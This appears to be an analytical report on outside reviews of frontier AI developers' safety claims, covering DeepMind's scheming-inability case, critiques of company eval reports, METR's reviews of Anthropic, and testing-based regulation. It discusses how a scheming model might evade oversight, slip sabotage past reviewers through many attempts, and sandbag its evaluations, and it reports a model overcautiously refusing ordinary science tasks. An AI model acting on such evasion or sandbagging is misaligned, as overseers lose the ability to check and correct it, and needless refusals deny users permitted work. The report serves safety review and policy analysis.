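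Critics who think that thresholds lose their force when judgement replaces measurement are right about only some decisions. Inconclusive tests matter little when a developer adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger. They matter more when a developer relies on its own staff's opinion to decide that a model is below a threshold, because the staff work for the company that benefits from the decision and nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

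Developers could restore some of that force without a new benchmark by stating in advance which results would change their conclusions. Anthropic did this for its biology trials, announcing how few critical failures it would consider notable. But it reported the survey of 18 people without saying how many yes answers would have led it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

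## Outside reviews of safety claims, and laws that rely on testing

In most of these release decisions, the company that built the model also tested it, interpreted the results and stood to profit from a favourable conclusion. Outside reviewers have since checked some of that reasoning, mostly from published documents, although METR also saw internal data at Anthropic. Some reviewers agreed with a company's conclusion but thought its evidence did not establish it.

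### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm while people used it inside the company, even if it had such goals. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
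2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth here means reaching a goal by a route that human overseers don't notice. Situational awareness means the model knows enough about its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it, to act on that knowledge. DeepMind supported the first premise with published literature and its own analysis of how a model might sabotage code, research or decisions. It supported the second with tests on proxy tasks.

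The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a reader's confidence in it depends on both. Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure of the second premise after seeing the test results but only 80 percent sure of the first. The reader should then be at least 75 percent sure of the conclusion. Perfect tests would raise this minimum to only 80 percent, because the remaining doubt is about what a model needs in order to do harm, and no test of the model can settle that.

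*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examined both premises. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering in which reviewers search for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a claim. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who write a safety case for their own product.

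The reviewers also praised DeepMind for stating a clear inability claim, which avoids the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good. They credited it with laying out the argument step by step, naming some of the weaknesses itself and releasing its tests for others to use. They considered the document unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a leading model, though that explicitness also made it easier to criticise.

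DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before the project began, and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers still could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers chose to judge the case by the standards for a deployment decision.

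That is a demanding standard for what may have been a research paper. Some of their complaints, such as the lack of a formal record of hazards or of numerical targets for reducing risk, matter much less if nobody relied on the document, but the problems with the premises matter either way.

### Severe harm without stealth

DeepMind based the first premise on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do the same. DeepMind described its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it.

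They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change and the usual checks failed to stop it, without anyone at the company having to hide anything.

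The CrowdStrike case is a better counter-example than the Knight Capital case. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold.

Both cases were also accidents, and how much this matters depends on which claim they are meant to refute. The safety case mostly discusses harm through scheming, but its main claim covers any severe harm from the model. After DeepMind clarified this, the reviewers understood that it had intended the broader claim, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. An accident that ordinary oversight failed to prevent is direct evidence against that assumption.

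The evidence is less direct for the narrower claim about scheming. The accidents show that one bad change can get past a company's checks, but not that a saboteur could have found such a change on purpose. But a saboteur has one advantage over chance, the ability to look for a change that reviewers are likely to accept.

The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. A model can work faster than a person and produce more work than people can realistically review, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. If reviewers catch 99 percent of harmful changes, for example, an employee who tries once has a 1 percent chance of success. If copies of a model make 200 independent attempts, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A company would probably notice obvious attacks long before the 200th, but it might dismiss a series of subtle flaws as ordinary bugs.

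DeepMind's premise also makes the argument depend on safeguards, so it is partly a control claim. The stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it, and without effective monitoring it needs none. The reviewers noted this ambiguity in their first reading. A company could therefore make the claim false by relaxing its oversight, without changing the model.

A reader would therefore need to know what the oversight consisted of. DeepMind did not say which teams would use the model, what tools it would have, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search.

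### One kind of evidence for the whole claim

For the second premise, DeepMind relied on behavioural tests, which record what a model does on a set of tasks. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They were reluctant to put numbers on this because the tests overlapped and any estimate would be highly subjective, so they used words:

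| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks that level of stealth in real deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real deployment | Weak |

The safety case depends on the claims about deployment, which have only weak support. A hypothetical example shows why support for the two kinds of claim can differ so much. Suppose a model that lacks the ability fails the tests 95 percent of the time. A model that has it might still fail 60 percent of the time, perhaps because it needs tools or background knowledge that the test environment doesn't provide. A failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a model that lacks the ability as for one that has it.

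Barrett and colleagues gave several reasons for their low ratings. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests were less independent of each other than one would expect from their number. It was unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the software and tools around it. DeepMind had also offered no proof that the model was not deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

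Sandbagging is an especially serious gap in a safety case about scheming. A model that can deceive its overseers might use that ability to fail a test of deception, so the tests are least reliable for the kind of model the case is meant to rule out. A low score for situational awareness offers some reassurance, because a model has to recognise a test before it can fail it on purpose, but the model could have deliberately failed the situational awareness test too. The developer therefore needs other evidence, such as results after further training on successful examples or signs of sandbagging in the model's internals.

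The reviewers went further and argued that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes deployment of a system whose inner workings nobody understands. Industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices test the product, but they also examine how the company develops it and manages risk.

This argument draws on experience in other fields. Evidence about a company's procedures could show why a test might have missed an ability, though it would not reveal an ability that every test had missed. For instance, Anthropic's software had been limiting some models to a fifth of the context they could handle, and an audit of testing procedures should find that sort of mistake.

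DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors of Gemini 2.5 Pro within four months. It did not say what observation would end that period early. METR estimated in February 2026 that the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, so a successor at the end of the period could be considerably more capable. Developers also want to improve the abilities in question. Planning helps a model be stealthy, and an agent that understands its circumstances is more useful to customers.

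The reviewers recommended that a safety case specify which model version and deployment it covers and which events require a new assessment. Their examples of such events include a model update, a jump in ability that monitoring detects, a wider deployment and new information about threats. A developer that followed this recommendation would not have to assume that abilities will grow at a predictable rate, but it would need continuous monitoring that can detect jumps in ability.

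The reviewers' initial notes already contained much of what they later developed. After reading the case individually, they agreed that it was incomplete, and the more experienced members found more of the problems. If they had been in closer contact with the developer, they could have sent it back then and asked for the missing information. A short first review may therefore be worth doing even when a developer can't wait three months for a full one.

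### Company reports that leave out the reasoning

DeepMind's safety case at least contained an argument that reviewers could follow. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, found that the ordinary test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly gave results and a conclusion without explaining how the results supported the conclusion.

In biology, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known threats but could not yet do so. Its o3 model did well on one of four tests, which OpenAI said was nearing saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores indicated that the model was below the threshold. DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that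 Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but this does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe, because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous.

The hacking reports had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI did not say what score it would have considered dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest safety, but DeepMind did not publish its thresholds either.

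Stein-Perlman also argued that companies were underestimating their models through poor elicitation. These were his most striking examples:

| Test | Company's first result | Later or outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench (AI research tasks), Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51, from METR |
| DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72, with several attempts |
| A set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100%, from other researchers |

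He called these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic had said that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. He did not think Meta's model had dangerous hacking abilities either, but Meta had drawn that conclusion from a test that could not support it, and the same reasoning might have cleared a dangerous model.

Some readers who replied to the post thought the companies' thresholds were more reasonable than Stein-Perlman did. One argued that existing tests didn't require long-term memory or continued learning, so a high score meant little for real work and companies were right to set very high thresholds. This is a fair point, and the later laboratory trial with novices gives it some support, but the complaint that the companies had not made that argument themselves still stands. Another reader asked who should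 decide what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this mattered, because he did not expect test results to have much effect on what the companies did.

Companies have since answered part of this criticism. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives a threshold for each biology test, and Anthropic said in advance how few critical failures in its biology trial it would consider notable. Both companies also began to rely on safeguards when tests could not rule out a danger, which makes the missing explanation less important for biology. It remains important wherever a company still claims that a model is below a threshold.

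### Right conclusions on weak evidence

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research. In May 2026, it published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report that argued Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate.

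METR mainly criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 staff members. It thought that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed, and its earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This error affected only about 6 percent of the sample, but it happened to favour Anthropic's conclusion. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

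METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had considered only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR published reviews of both the original report and the planned changes, so readers could see what the outside review had changed.

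Testing Anthropic's next models independently was harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not establish the bound without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions or pursued the wrong measure of success. METR also based this judgment on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

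By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. METR supplemented these with its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access. This is a sensible way to assess a model that is too capable for METR's tasks to measure, but the review is no longer an independent measurement, because an error in Anthropic's scores would carry over into METR's conclusion.

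### What reviewers may see and say

A reviewer's terms of access affect both what it can find and what it can publish. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of Anthropic's August report from the internal version of that document alone. In November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation of Anthropic's research. The terms differed considerably:

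| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's data and ten business days of testing | It could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review (October) | The internal risk report | It could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration (November) | About 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews | It could redact non-public information, and did so extensively |

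METR takes no payment for this work, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it also uses for its own research. A developer that disliked a review could offer less access next time. METR contradicted Anthropic in November, which is some evidence that this risk has not silenced it, but outsiders cannot know which reviews would have been harsher on different terms.

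The November investigation was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

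Publishing the redacted details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could increase the risk that METR was studying, if they would let competitors do the same. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep them secret, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

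### Just under two, or about two

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether AI progress had sped up enough to cross the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic gives a doubling of the pace as an example of what would cross it. In its public report in August, the company described AI's effect on its research as significant but less than a doubling.

According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from data in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

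METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public wording was a problem because it presented an uncertain estimate as an established upper limit. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter by itself. For October, METR's main analysis of Anthropic's capability index gave a speed-up of about 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Data this uncertain can't establish whether a company is above or below 2. If the threshold is meant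 to give early warning, a developer should treat such a result as a possible crossing.

METR judged, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress may have been slower on tasks that are harder to define and grade. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later increase look larger.

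Inside access did help show whether Anthropic's progress had jumped once or kept accelerating, which public data had left unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models fit a single jump at Mythos Preview. The scores of newer, unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on expected progress.

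Critics have also questioned METR's interpretation. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, by its own subjective estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses an existing model of research in which:

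software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would multiply progress by about 1.46, and doubling computing power alone by about 1.37. METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used to test ideas.

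The exponent of 0.55 also casts doubt on Anthropic's reasoning in April, which implied a much smaller exponent. At 0.55, and with computing power held fixed, the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported then would already speed up software progress by a factor of about 2.1. People probably overestimate their own productivity, and software is only one source of AI progress, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed its threshold in April.

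### Safeguards that outsiders couldn't see

Most outside testers don't get the access METR does and have to test the product a company sells, so their results can reflect the product's safeguards as well as the model's abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards against using the model to develop other leading language models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, which said users would not be able to see when these were active. The safeguards would make the model less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity or using a lightly retrained version.

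Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, which is negligible for ordinary customers. But a researcher testing how well Fable 5 could do AI research would mostly have sent the kind of request the safeguards targeted. If the model scored badly, the researcher could not have told whether it lacked the ability or had been limited by the safeguards. The system card disclosed that such safeguards existed, but not when they had affected a particular answer.

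Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. Fable 5 now visibly redirects such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic updated the system card on 11 June to describe the new behaviour. Outside testers can now tell which answers came from Fable 5.

Visible safeguards still complicate a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks on the Agents' Last Exam test. The article says the model mistook science questions for dangerous biology or hacking and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and that the software recorded the switch only in a separate log. The testers therefore compared Fable 5 with other models both on tasks it completed alone and on tasks where Opus 4.8 produced part or all of the answer.

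Suppose Fable 5 completes 65 percent of tasks alone and solves 80 percent of those, while its safeguards switch the other 35 percent to Opus 4.8, which solves half. The combined score is about 70 percent, but a tester who counts every switch as a failure would report 52 percent. All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 80 percent is closest to Fable 5's ability, though only on tasks that didn't trigger a safeguard, and the combined score describes what a customer would get. None of them is a good basis for claiming that Fable 5 lacks a capability, which requires testing it with its safeguards off.

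Besides safeguards, data retention was also an obstacle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on being able to retain the data. The foundation would have had to hand over test questions that it keeps secret to prevent contamination.

### What rules based on testing have to settle

In all these cases, outsiders saw what the company chose to show them. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman has supported giving them access like that of employees, but a company that offers such access voluntarily can withdraw it.

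Public rules such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act can make testing or disclosure compulsory. The reviews suggest what to look for in these rules. Requiring developers to publish test results would not have answered Stein-Perlman's criticism, because the companies he criticised had published results. To address it, a rule would also have to require developers to explain why the results support their conclusion and what results would change it.

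Who judges the explanation matters just as much. If a developer can redact the evidence before anyone else sees it, the public has to trust either the developer or a reviewer whose work it can't check. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers state what confidential evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. A government agency could be one of those reviewers. A company that builds a product on someone else's model also needs evidence about that model for its own safety case. According to Barrett and colleagues, developers do not currently provide safety cases for this purpose.

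Abilities that appear between tests are harder to cover. A rule that requires testing only before public release would miss a model that a company uses internally for months, and METR's data from Anthropic suggest that unreleased models can be well ahead of public ones. Requiring tests at fixed intervals would cover internal models, but the gaps between tests would become more dangerous as progress speeds up. Triggers like those the DeepMind reviewers proposed would tie testing to the model's actual progress, if someone other than the developer can check whether a trigger has occurred.

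Reviews also have to keep pace with model releases. METR published its summaries of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks apart. A review that took as long as the DeepMind one would have finished at about the time the next model arrived. Six qualified people working full time could do the same four person-months of work in about three weeks, if they were available and the developer answered their questions promptly.

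Based on his analysis, Tadepalli favours a rule that would instead limit the computing power companies use for research. Regulators could enforce such a limit without testing models' capabilities. Its effect on safety would depend on how much of the acceleration comes from computing power, which he and METR disagree about.
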